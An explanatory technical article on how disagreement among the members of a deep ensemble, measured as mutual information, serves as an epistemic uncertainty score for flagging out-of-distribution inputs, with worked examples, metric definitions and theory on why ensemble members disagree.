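# Ensemble disagreement as epistemic uncertainty for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

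## What is an ensemble, and what does it mean to flag an unfamiliar input?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, called members, that are trained for the same task and whose predictions are combined into one. Members trained on the same data tend to give similar answers on inputs that resemble that data, and researchers generally expect them to disagree on inputs that do not. A statistic called mutual information (MI) measures this disagreement. Engineers use it to estimate how much of a prediction's uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and to flag inputs of a kind the training data did not contain.

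### A classifier with no way to decline

Even a single model needs such a flag. In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Gal (2016) imagines a website that identifies a dog's breed from a photograph, using a model trained only on pictures of dogs. If a visitor uploads a photograph of a cat, the site still returns a dog breed, because those are the model's only possible outputs.

The reason lies in the last step of the calculation. A neural network classifier computes one score zₖ for each class in its training data, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

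pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

These probabilities are positive and sum to 1 whatever the input. Suppose the site covers beagles, poodles and terriers, and the cat produces the scores 4, 0 and 0, which softmax turns into 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. Scores of −6, −10 and −10 give the same result, because only the differences between scores count. So a photograph that fits every breed badly can still get a 96% probability of being a beagle if it fits the other breeds somewhat worse.

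Flagging an input lets the system do something other than act on its prediction. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a food classifier that should reject the selfies people upload to it, and a self-driving car that should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene unlike any in its training. Gal adds another fallback, in which a fast model handles most inputs and a slower, more elaborate one handles the uncertain cases. False alarms waste labour or time in all of these cases, so a detector that flags too many familiar inputs is of little use.

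The obvious candidate for a flag is the spread of the probabilities themselves. Entropy measures it:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. A prediction of (1, 0) has an entropy of 0, (0.9, 0.1) has 0.33 nats, and an even split between two classes has ln 2, or 0.69. The beagle prediction above has 0.18 nats out of a maximum of 1.10 for three classes, which is low enough to look like an ordinary confident answer. Networks also make confident mistakes on normal pictures. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, that a network wrongly labelled "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall" with probabilities of 83% and 88%.

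### Several networks, one averaged prediction

A deep ensemble is an ensemble of neural networks that differ only in their random initialisation (the random numbers that fill a network before training) and in the order of the training data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed it as a way to estimate uncertainty, with five members as the default. They trained every member on the whole data set. The older technique of giving each member its own random resample made their results worse; such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. To predict, they averaged the probabilities of the M members with equal weight:

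p(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x)

Averaging the members' predictions can hide disagreement between them. Suppose two members classify a picture as cat or dog, and both return (0.5, 0.5). Now suppose instead that one returns (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99). The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, and its entropy, called the total entropy, is 0.69 nats. The average entropy, which is the mean of the members' own entropies, is 0.69 nats in the first case but only 0.06 in the second. Mutual information is total entropy minus average entropy, so it is zero in the first case and about 0.64 nats in the second.

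Statisticians call the uncertainty in these two situations aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin for a dice player, applies to a fair coin, which has a 50% chance of heads even for someone who has watched it land ten thousand times. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge, applies to a coin that nobody has examined. It also deserves an even bet, but it might be fair, bent or two-headed, and a few dozen tosses would help to tell which. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. The possible answers are the same as for a coin toss, but a dictionary settles the question. Both terms are older than machine learning, and *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk et al., 2023) traces them from the history of probability, where they separated stable frequencies from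 degrees of belief, through the modelling literature of the 1990s to deep learning. Researchers commonly read average entropy as the aleatoric part of a prediction's uncertainty and MI as the epistemic part, though some dispute this reading.

The usual justification comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over all possible settings of a network's parameters and uses the training data to update it to a posterior, which gives more weight to settings that explain the data well. The ideal prediction averages over the whole posterior. No one can compute that average exactly for a large network, but a handful of trained networks can stand in for samples from the posterior. Each network is one way of accounting for the data, and where they differ, the data are not enough to determine the answer. The analogy is loose, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented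 deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. Smith and Gal (2018) explain in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that an ensemble would match the true posterior only if the posterior consisted of many separate peaks of about equal weight and training from random starts reached each peak about equally often.

### What counts as unfamiliar

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Strictly speaking, these labels describe distributions, and a single input takes its label from the distribution it came from. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, defines one distribution as OOD relative to another when nearly all of its probability falls where the other has almost none. Its example is a photograph of a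 car given to a classifier of animals.

Test data can differ from training data through semantic shift, where new classes appear, or through covariate shift, where the inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same. In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a vision system that encounters a bicycle, a category missing from its training data, and covariate shift with a system that encounters familiar categories at night.

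Whether a detector should flag covariate shift is a matter of convention, and researchers follow different ones. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) counts both covariate and semantic shift as OOD. Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, because a blurry dog is still a dog and a good classifier should recognise it. Yang and colleagues describe semantic shift as the mainstream target, but make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where designers may want a model to refuse any input that deviates from its training distribution. Flagging the blurry dog is therefore correct on one benchmark and an error on another, so every detection figure in this field depends on the convention its benchmark uses.

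Benchmarks also grade OOD data by difficulty. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues use two other collections of object photographs as near OOD, after removing 1,203 pictures that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. Their far OOD sets contain digits, textures and scenery, which differ from the training images in both meaning and simple pixel statistics. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for this grouping by meaning, so they sorted its test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. The near OOD sets for ImageNet are therefore, by definition, the ones those detectors found harder to detect.

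### Grading a detector

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. Inputs that score above the threshold get a flag, and the rest pass as ID. Take MI as the score and suppose ten inputs, half of them OOD, with these invented values in nats:

| Inputs | MI of each |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.20 |
| OOD | 0.03, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. There are 25 such pairs here. The OOD input at 0.03 scores higher than two ID inputs, the one at 0.15 scores higher than four, and the remaining three score higher than all five. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient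 for comparing methods but less useful for running a detector, where a threshold has to be chosen.

FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that at least 95% of ID inputs pass. Lower values are better. With only five ID inputs, all five must pass, so the threshold is just above 0.20. Two of the five OOD inputs fall below it, so FPR@95 is 40%.

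The same change can affect the two metrics very differently. Lowering the MI of the one odd ID input from 0.20 to 0.06 raises AUROC only from 0.84 to 0.88, but halves FPR@95 from 40% to 20%. FPR@95, unlike AUROC, also depends on which class is called "positive", which can cause confusion. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. On the original ten inputs, that is 60%.

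### From choosing experiments to flagging inputs

Mutual information came to this task from statistics. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's information theory to compare experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to inform a decision. Lindley's measure is the amount by which an experiment's result will, on average, reduce uncertainty about the unknown parameters. Statisticians went on to use the measure to design experiments and named it after Lindley, as Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) recount in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*.

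In active learning, a machine faces the same problem when it chooses which unlabelled input a human should label next. Earlier researchers, including David MacKay in 1992, had applied the information criterion directly, which meant computing the entropy of a distribution over all the parameters and updating that distribution for every candidate input and every possible label. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) avoided this in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* by using the symmetry of mutual information. The information a label would give about the parameters equals the information the parameters would give about the label, and the second quantity requires only the current posterior and entropies over a few classes. The criterion selects inputs for which individual parameter settings give confident predictions but the averaged prediction is uncertain.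 They called it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, and applied it to Gaussian process classifiers, which involve no neural network.

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gave deep learning a fast way to sample parameters. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units of a network. If the switching continues at prediction time, each pass through the network uses a slightly different set of weights, and Gal and Ghahramani showed that these passes can be treated as approximate samples from a posterior. Computing MI then takes a few dozen passes and some arithmetic. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They started from 20 labelled images and used each selection rule to add ten more at a time. BALD reached 5% error with 335 images, while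 random choice needed 835. But the plain entropy of the averaged prediction needed only 355, and an even simpler rule, one minus the highest averaged probability, needed 295. The experiment is therefore good evidence for choosing uncertain inputs, but only weak evidence for using MI to choose them.

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) calls the average entropy aleatoric and the remainder, MI, epistemic. In one toy problem, with 750 points in three clusters and noise that varied from place to place, MI rose in the gaps between the clusters, where data were scarce, but total entropy failed to pick the gaps out. In another, a small simulated system with random dynamics, MI peaked in a corner where the dynamics were hard to learn, although the data were thinnest in a different corner.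 This behavior is useful for active learning, but it shows that MI does not always track distance from the training data.

Smith and Gal stated that hope explicitly. They studied adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network confidently give wrong answers, and hypothesised that such images lie away from the region that natural images occupy. To see which inputs raise entropy and MI, they blended pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Blending in the compressed code of an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images) produced plausible but ambiguous digits, while blending pixel by pixel produced overlays that resemble no digit. Entropy rose for both. MI stayed roughly flat for the ambiguous digits and peaked on the overlays, as a novelty detector's score should.

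MI did less well on photographs of cats and dogs, where it separated adversarial images from ordinary and noisy ones with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.73 across three kinds of attack at two strengths. The entropy of the same dropout network's predictions scored between 0.05 and 0.48, worse than guessing, because the attacks made those predictions more confident than they were on natural images. Smith and Gal also combined several dropout networks, each trained from a different random initialization, and computed MI over all their forward passes together. On MNIST, even a small ensemble of this kind removed some of the regions where a single dropout network confidently classified meaningless images.

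## How does mutual information turn disagreement into a number?

Mutual information is total entropy minus average entropy. A few lines of algebra show why this difference measures disagreement and why it can't be negative.

### From a subtraction to a divergence

Write pₘₖ for the probability that member m gives to class k, and p̄ₖ for the average of these probabilities over the M members. The total entropy is

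H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ

Now replace the p̄ₖ in front of the logarithm with the average it stands for:

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ ln p̄ₖ

Since ln p̄ₖ equals ln pₘₖ − ln(pₘₖ / p̄ₖ), the sum splits in two:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ [−Σₖ pₘₖ ln pₘₖ] + (1/M) Σₘ [Σₖ pₘₖ ln(pₘₖ / p̄ₖ)]

The first bracket is member m's entropy, so the first term is the average entropy of the members. The second term is the remainder, MI. Its bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of member m's prediction from the averaged one. If the labels followed member m's prediction, a forecaster who used the averaged prediction instead would lose this much log probability per label, on average. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so MI is never negative and is zero only when every member makes the same prediction.

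The mean of these divergences is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is what Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) call the epistemic term of a finite ensemble in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Published values use different scales. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement as the sum of the KL divergences, which is M times MI. Wimmer and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, so their values are in bits (one bit is 0.693 nats).

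Another way to interpret MI is to imagine that someone picks a member at random, draws a label from that member's prediction and announces only the label. MI is the information that this label carries about which member it came from, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. The label carries no such information if all members predict alike, and it identifies the member if each is certain of a different class. In the Bayesian version, the unknown is the full setting of a network's parameters, which the ensemble limits to M networks.

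### The calculation

For one input, the procedure is short:

1. Run the input through all M members and keep their class probabilities.
2. Average the probabilities class by class.
3. Compute the entropy of the averaged prediction. This is the total entropy.
4. Compute the entropy of each member's prediction and take the mean. This is the average entropy.
5. Subtract the average entropy from the total entropy.

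Nearly all the computation is in the first step. Step 2 has to average probabilities because p̄ is their plain mean in the derivation. Some ensembles average the members' raw scores and then apply softmax, which can make the subtraction give an invalid result. For example, suppose two members return (0.99, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.5). Averaging their probabilities gives an MI of 0.19 nats. Averaging their scores gives a more confident combined prediction, and the subtraction gives −0.07, but an amount of information can't be negative.

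### Five members and two classes

Suppose five members classify pictures as cat or dog. Here are four possible outcomes, with all entropies in nats:

| Case | Members' probabilities of "cat" | Averaged | Total entropy | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | five at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| (b) | five at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (c) | three at 0.99, two at 0.01 | 0.598 | 0.674 | 0.056 | 0.618 |
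| (d) | three at 0.7, two at 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.690 | 0.611 | 0.079 |

In case (c), the averaged probability of "cat" is (3 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.01) / 5 = 0.598. The total entropy is −0.598 ln 0.598 − 0.402 ln 0.402 = 0.674. Each member's own entropy is 0.056, because (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) are equally concentrated. The mutual information is the difference, 0.618.

The other two readings give the same number. Each of the three members in the majority has a KL divergence of 0.462 from the averaged prediction, and each of the two in the minority has 0.851, since the average is further from their predictions. The mean of the five is 0.618. In the guessing game, the five members are equally likely before the guesser hears a label, so the entropy is ln 5, or 1.609 nats. Hearing "cat" makes the three majority members much more likely, and hearing "dog" does the same for the other two. The label reduces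 the entropy to 0.992 nats on average, which is again a drop of about 0.618.

Total entropy hardly separates (b), (c) and (d), which lie within 0.02 nats of one another, but MI separates them widely. The vote is three to two in both (c) and (d), yet MI is about eight times higher in (c). In (d), members lean towards opposite answers at only 70%, so they are not very far apart, and both sides are close to the averaged prediction of 54%. Xia and Bouganis (2022) explain in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that high MI requires members to disagree confidently. The members' uncertainty also limits how high MI can go. Total entropy cannot exceed 0.693 nats with two classes, so an average entropy of 0.611 leaves at most 0.082 for MI, and (d) reaches 0.079.

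Case (a) is difficult for detection because the picture might be an ordinary cat or a car that all five networks classify as a cat. The calculation uses only the ten probabilities, so identical outputs give identical scores, however different the input is from the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they gave letters to an ensemble trained on handwritten digits. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. They disagreed more on letters that looked less like digits, so the measure did respond to some unfamiliar shapes.

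### A ceiling set by the number of members

The guessing game also shows how large MI can get. A label with C possible values carries at most ln C nats of information about anything. The identity of one of M equally likely members is worth ln M nats, and no label can reveal more than there is to know. So

MI ≤ ln min(C, M)

Christensen and colleagues prove this bound in a similar way. The mutual information of a five-member ensemble cannot exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and it reaches that value only if each member puts all its probability on a different class. With ten members, the maximum is 2.30 nats.

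With two classes, mutual information is at most ln 2, or 0.693, for any ensemble of two or more members. An ensemble of five can't quite reach that because its members can't split evenly. Its maximum is 0.673, when three members are certain of one class and two are certain of the other, so case (c) is already close to the maximum.

The ceiling matters most when there are many classes. ImageNet has 1,000, so total entropy can reach 6.91 nats. If a five-member ensemble's averaged prediction were spread evenly over all of them, at least 5.30 of those nats would have to be average entropy, whatever the reason for the uncertainty. So a finding that most of the uncertainty is aleatoric may partly reflect the ensemble's size. Christensen and colleagues also find that, even within these broad limits, some pairs of values at low average entropy are impossible for a finite ensemble, which is relevant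 to why measured disagreement shrinks in large models.

MI also cannot exceed total entropy, because it equals total entropy minus the members' average entropy, which is never negative. In case (a), total entropy is 0.056 nats, so MI could not have been higher than that, however the members disagreed. Smith and Gal point out that an adversarial attack that makes the averaged prediction confident therefore forces MI down as well.

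### Why small ensembles read low

Five trained networks are a small sample of all the networks that the same training procedure could have produced. If half of all possible networks would answer (0.99, 0.01) for a picture and the other half (0.01, 0.99), the population's average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) and its MI is 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637. A two-member ensemble has a 50% chance of drawing both members from the same half, which gives an MI of zero, and a 50% chance of drawing one from each, which gives 0.637. Its expected MI is therefore only 0.319. The expected MI rises to 0.528 with five members and 0.586 with ten.

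This downward bias is general. Average entropy is a plain mean over members, so even a small sample estimates it without bias. Total entropy is underestimated because a sample's averaged prediction varies around the population's, and entropy is a concave function. The entropy of the sample's averaged prediction is therefore, on average, lower than the entropy of the population's averaged prediction. Christensen and colleagues show that if the members are independent draws from one population, the expected shortfall in MI is exactly the expected KL divergence of the ensemble's averaged prediction from the population's. This shortfall shrinks as members are added, so MI can rise with ensemble size even when nothing about the networks or the data has changed.

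The jackknife, a correction that the statistician Maurice Quenouille described in 1956, estimates this shortfall by leaving out one member at a time. Let MI₋ᵢ be the value computed without member i. The corrected estimate is

MI_jack = M × MI − ((M − 1)/M) Σᵢ MI₋ᵢ

To see why the correction works, suppose the true value is T and the bias is roughly −b/M for some constant b. On average, the full ensemble then gives T − b/M, and the ensembles of M − 1 networks give T − b/(M − 1). Multiplying the first by M and the second by M − 1, then subtracting, leaves T. The calculation uses probabilities the networks have already produced, so they don't need to be run again.

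In the imaginary population, the correction raises the expected five-member estimate from 0.528 to 0.659, which changes the error from 0.109 below the true value to 0.022 above it. Individual corrected values can still be impossibly high. In case (c), leaving out a member of the majority gives 0.637 and leaving out one of the minority gives 0.512, so the corrected value is 0.741. Mutual information for two-class predictions cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. Christensen and colleagues warn that the correction may not remove the bias in small samples, particularly when predictions are close to certainty, as they are here. When they trained real ensembles on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the corrected averages stayed mostly flat as they added members, except in ensembles with fewer members than classes, where the ceiling still limited the values.

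The correction also cannot recover predictions that the sample missed. If all five members come from the same half of the population, which happens one time in sixteen, MI is zero with any one of them left out, and the jackknife estimate is zero as well. Wimmer and colleagues note that training costs usually limit deep ensembles to five or ten members, so rare predictions are systematically undersampled. If one network in twenty would classify a picture as a dog, a five-member ensemble has a 77% chance of containing no such network.

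How much this bias matters depends on how the score is used. It would do little harm to AUROC if it lowered every score by a similar amount, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank inputs. Thresholds are more sensitive, and one chosen with five members will flag more inputs if the ensemble grows to ten. Comparing raw MI between ensembles of different sizes is the least safe use.

### Votes and variances

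Counting votes is the crudest of the simpler ways to put a number on disagreement. Query by committee, an active-learning method from 1992, samples several models that fit the labels so far and requests a new label where their votes are most evenly split. As Houlsby and colleagues point out, vote counts ignore each model's confidence, so cases (c) and (d) get the same score. Vote counts can even rank two inputs in the opposite order from MI. Suppose three members give "cat" a probability of 0.99 and two give it 0.55. The vote is unanimous, yet MI is 0.17, more than twice its value in case (d), where the vote is three to two.

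Houlsby and colleagues compared vote counting with mutual information. Vote counting did poorly on an artificial data set with a block of noisy points along the boundary between two classes, because votes also split where the labels themselves are random. On most of their other data sets, it did only slightly worse than mutual information.

Variance keeps the members' confidence. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), on telling real astronomical events from image artefacts, scores disagreement by the standard deviation of the members' probabilities. Variance has a decomposition of its own, which Depeweg and colleagues set beside the entropy one. Code the label as 1 for cat and 0 for dog. The variance of the label under the averaged prediction is then the members' average variance plus the variance of their probabilities:

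p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(1 − pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ − p̄)²

This gives 0.240 = 0.010 + 0.230 in case (c) and 0.248 = 0.210 + 0.038 in case (d). The disagreement term, the second on the right, is six times as large in (c) as in (d), while MI is eight times as large.

The two scores are close relatives. Smith and Gal showed that a rough expansion of the logarithm turns MI into the summed variance of the class probabilities, and offered this as a reason why the variance had worked for detecting adversarial examples. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, derived a sharper relation for large training sets, assuming that the model family contains the true distribution. To a first approximation,

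MI ≈ ½ Σₖ Var(pₖ) / pₖ

where Var(pₖ) is the variance of the predicted probability of class k. For case (d) this gives 0.077, close to the exact 0.079. For case (c) it gives 0.48 instead of 0.618, because the approximation assumes small differences between members.

Dividing by pₖ means that the same spread produces a higher MI when the average prediction is close to certain. Two members that predict 0.45 and 0.55 have the same variance as two that predict 0.01 and 0.11, but MI is 0.005 for the first pair and 0.026 for the second. Jain and Bates find this sensible for a measure of missing knowledge, because if the true outcome is nearly certain and the predictions still vary, more data should be able to resolve the disagreement. In their approximation, MI is also proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

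A detector that uses variance will therefore rank some inputs differently from one that uses MI, mostly where the averaged prediction is close to 0 or 1. Researchers have also proposed other replacements for MI because of doubts about whether it measures ignorance. All of these scores share the limitation of case (a): they depend only on the members' outputs, so a car gets the same score as a familiar cat if it produces the same five predictions.

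## Why would members disagree on inputs unlike their training data?

Mutual information can flag an unfamiliar input only if the members' predictions for it differ. The usual argument that they will differ has five steps:

1. Training makes the members' predictions similar where there are data.
2. It leaves their predictions free elsewhere.
3. Random initialisation and data order lead each member to use that freedom differently.
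4. The resulting functions assign different class probabilities to an unfamiliar input.
5. MI on that input is therefore high.

None of this holds automatically, and a very small model already shows where it can fail.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model predicts f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 0) with target 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so it brings w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ unchanged. A trained member therefore predicts x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₂ still has its random starting value.

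All members predict 1 for the training input. For (0, 1), each predicts its own starting value of w₂, so they disagree. For (5, 0), they all predict 5, although this input is further from the training example than (0, 1). The members' weights can differ only in directions that the training inputs do not cover, so the members agree on any input with no component in those directions, however far it is from the training data.

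Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives the general formula for linear models with more weights than training examples. If the starting weights have standard deviation α, the variance of the members' predictions is α²‖x⊥‖², where x⊥ is the part of the input that no combination of training inputs can reproduce. An exact Bayesian calculation gives τ²‖x⊥‖², where τ is the prior standard deviation of the weights. The ensemble's variance is off by a factor of (α/τ)², and α is only a training setting. Young concludes that disagreement reflects how the members were trained, not how much is unknown. This error matters less for detection, because a constant factor does not change how inputs rank, so in this model the ensemble's variance and the exact one would give the same AUROC.

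Young also built a problem in which training removes members' freedom to disagree. In each round, a hidden coin sets the final label with 90% reliability, and the data available beforehand are unrelated to the coin. Eight small networks trained over many rounds to predict the final label, and all learned the best prediction, 50:50. Their MI fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035, although knowing the coin would still have provided 0.368 nats of information about the label. An ordinary deep ensemble, trained on one fixed data set, falls between these two extremes.

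### A case where the argument works

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) sets the covariance between the values at two inputs. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on the distance between them:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²)

The length scale l controls how quickly the covariance fades. Before any data arrive, the variance is k(x, x) = 1 everywhere. After one exact observation, the variance at distance d from it is

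Var(x) = 1 − exp(−d² / l²)

With l = 1, the posterior variance is 0 at the observed point, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. Functions drawn from this posterior are like members of an ideal ensemble. They all pass through the observed point, but at a distance of 2 they vary almost as much as functions drawn from the prior.

With more observations, the variance is the constant k(x, x) minus a weighted sum of the kernel's values between x and the training inputs. That sum resembles a kernel density estimate, a standard estimate of how densely data lie around a point. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) therefore describes the uncertainty as roughly a constant minus p(x), the density of the training inputs. An OOD detector needs this property, since uncertainty then rises as the density falls.

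### The prior decides what happens away from the data

This good behaviour comes from the RBF kernel, which is a choice of prior over functions, and not from Bayesian inference itself. D'Angelo and Henning give a counterexample with two hypotheses, g and h, which differ at every input. Once the data rule out h, no uncertainty remains at any input, even one unlike the training data.

A useful prior can have the same effect. In another of their examples, the data come from a periodic function. A Gaussian process with a periodic kernel had about half the test error of one with an RBF kernel (0.014 against 0.029), but its uncertainty no longer showed where the data were. The periodic kernel encodes the assumption that the pattern continues, so uncertainty stayed low beyond the data. That confidence is justified if the function is periodic. D'Angelo and Henning see a general trade-off, since prior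 knowledge that improves predictions also narrows the set of functions that could disagree.

A neural network's architecture and the distribution of its weights together imply a prior over functions. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, this prior is a Gaussian process with a known kernel, so exact inference is possible. D'Angelo and Henning used this to compare architectures on a simple problem with two clusters of points. For networks of the common ReLU units, which output max(0, z), the prior variance depends on the input's magnitude, and the kernel does not fall steadily with distance. Their uncertainty matched the data poorly. Networks with cosine units have a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and their uncertainty rose away from the clusters, as it should. Finite networks, sampled by a slow but accurate method, behaved much like the infinite ones. All of these architectures fitted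 the data well, so comparing their test accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

Even the RBF kernel did not excel on images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart and tested them on OOD images that included pictures of clothing. Some of these images were closer to the training digits, pixel by pixel, than some test digits were. A length scale short enough to make all the OOD images look novel therefore makes some test digits look novel too.

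### Training randomness and data sampling

The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the data order. Their disagreement therefore cannot reveal an error caused by something they all share, such as the training data or the architecture.

Another training set of the same size would also have produced different networks, and a deep ensemble doesn't sample that variation. Jain and Bates measured how much it leaves out using the bootstrap, a statistical technique that imitates drawing fresh data, in this case by randomly weighting the existing examples. For CIFAR-10, they made 25 reweighted versions of the training set and trained 25 networks with different seeds on each. The MI of the whole collection is exactly the sum of two parts. The average MI among networks trained on the same version comes from training randomness, and the MI among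 the versions' averaged predictions comes from data sampling.

| Data set | Data-sampling part relative to training part | Ordinary deep ensemble relative to training part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| AG News (news articles) | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.66 | 0.84 |

Training randomness was the larger part in all four cases, and an ordinary deep ensemble captured most of it. The two also ranked inputs similarly, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. The omission matters most for the skin lesions, which had only 900 training images.

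Jain and Bates also prove that the bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian MI as the data grow, and they use this result to justify deep ensembles. But the proof assumes that the model family contains the true model and that the data identify its parameters. If both assumptions held and training found the best fit, the random seed would hardly matter. In the experiments, the seed mattered more than the data did, so the theorem gives little support to a Bayesian interpretation of the part of the uncertainty that deep ensembles measure. The ratios also come from ordinary test inputs and may differ for OOD inputs.

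### What very wide networks keep from their starting functions

A network computes some function even before training, and random weights make this starting function, f₀, different for every member. The theory of very wide networks shows what becomes of it. Its central object is the neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′), which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. As the layers widen, this kernel approaches a fixed function that is the same for every random start and stays constant during training. A member trained to convergence on squared error then computes

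f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ [Y − f₀(X)]

where X stands for the training inputs and Y for their targets. Training adds a correction to the starting function, based on its errors at the training inputs.

With a single training example (x₁, y₁), the formula becomes f(x) = f₀(x) + c(x)[y₁ − f₀(x₁)], where c(x) = Θ(x, x₁) / Θ(x₁, x₁). Suppose y₁ = 1. Before training, one member outputs 0.4 at x₁ and −0.8 at a new input, and another outputs −0.2 and 0.6. At x₁, c is 1, so both members output 1 after training. If c is 0.5 at the new input, their outputs there become −0.5 and 1.2. If c is 0, they stay at −0.8 and 0.6.

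He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, write each trained member as a mean that all members share plus a remainder of its own:

γ(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ f₀(X)

The remainder is zero at the training inputs and generally nonzero elsewhere, as the argument for disagreement requires. However, it is not a Bayesian posterior, because the starting functions would need a covariance proportional to Θ, which they do not have in standard networks. He et al. show that adding a suitable untrained random function to each member supplies the missing variance.

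*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) draws the opposite conclusion from the same theory, claiming that infinitely wide networks of a given architecture all reach the same function whatever their initialisation, so their disagreement vanishes. The formula above contradicts this, because f₀ remains random at infinite width and so γ(x) does not vanish. Kirsch may have confused the trained function with the kernel, which does become independent of initialisation, as *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work.

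Kirsch's statement holds for networks whose starting function is zero. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies networks of this kind, in which the hidden units are random and fixed and only the output weights are trained, starting from zero. These models converge to a single function as they widen. At finite width, the variance among them equals the expected squared difference between one model's prediction and the infinitely wide model's, so it measures how much a prediction would change if the model were larger. Dern and colleagues show that this variance is proportional to a Gaussian process's posterior variance if the hidden units' outputs are Gaussian, but the two differed substantially with ReLU units. In ordinary networks, measured disagreement also shrinks as the network gets larger, but it does not vanish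 in the infinite-width limit.

### Two sources of disagreement at finite width

In a network of finite width, the kernel also varies between members. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, separate its effect from that of the starting function. The variance due to the starting function remains at any width, while the variance due to the kernel falls in proportion to 1/width. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the first rose with the input's distance from the training points, and the second depended on the angle between the input and those points.

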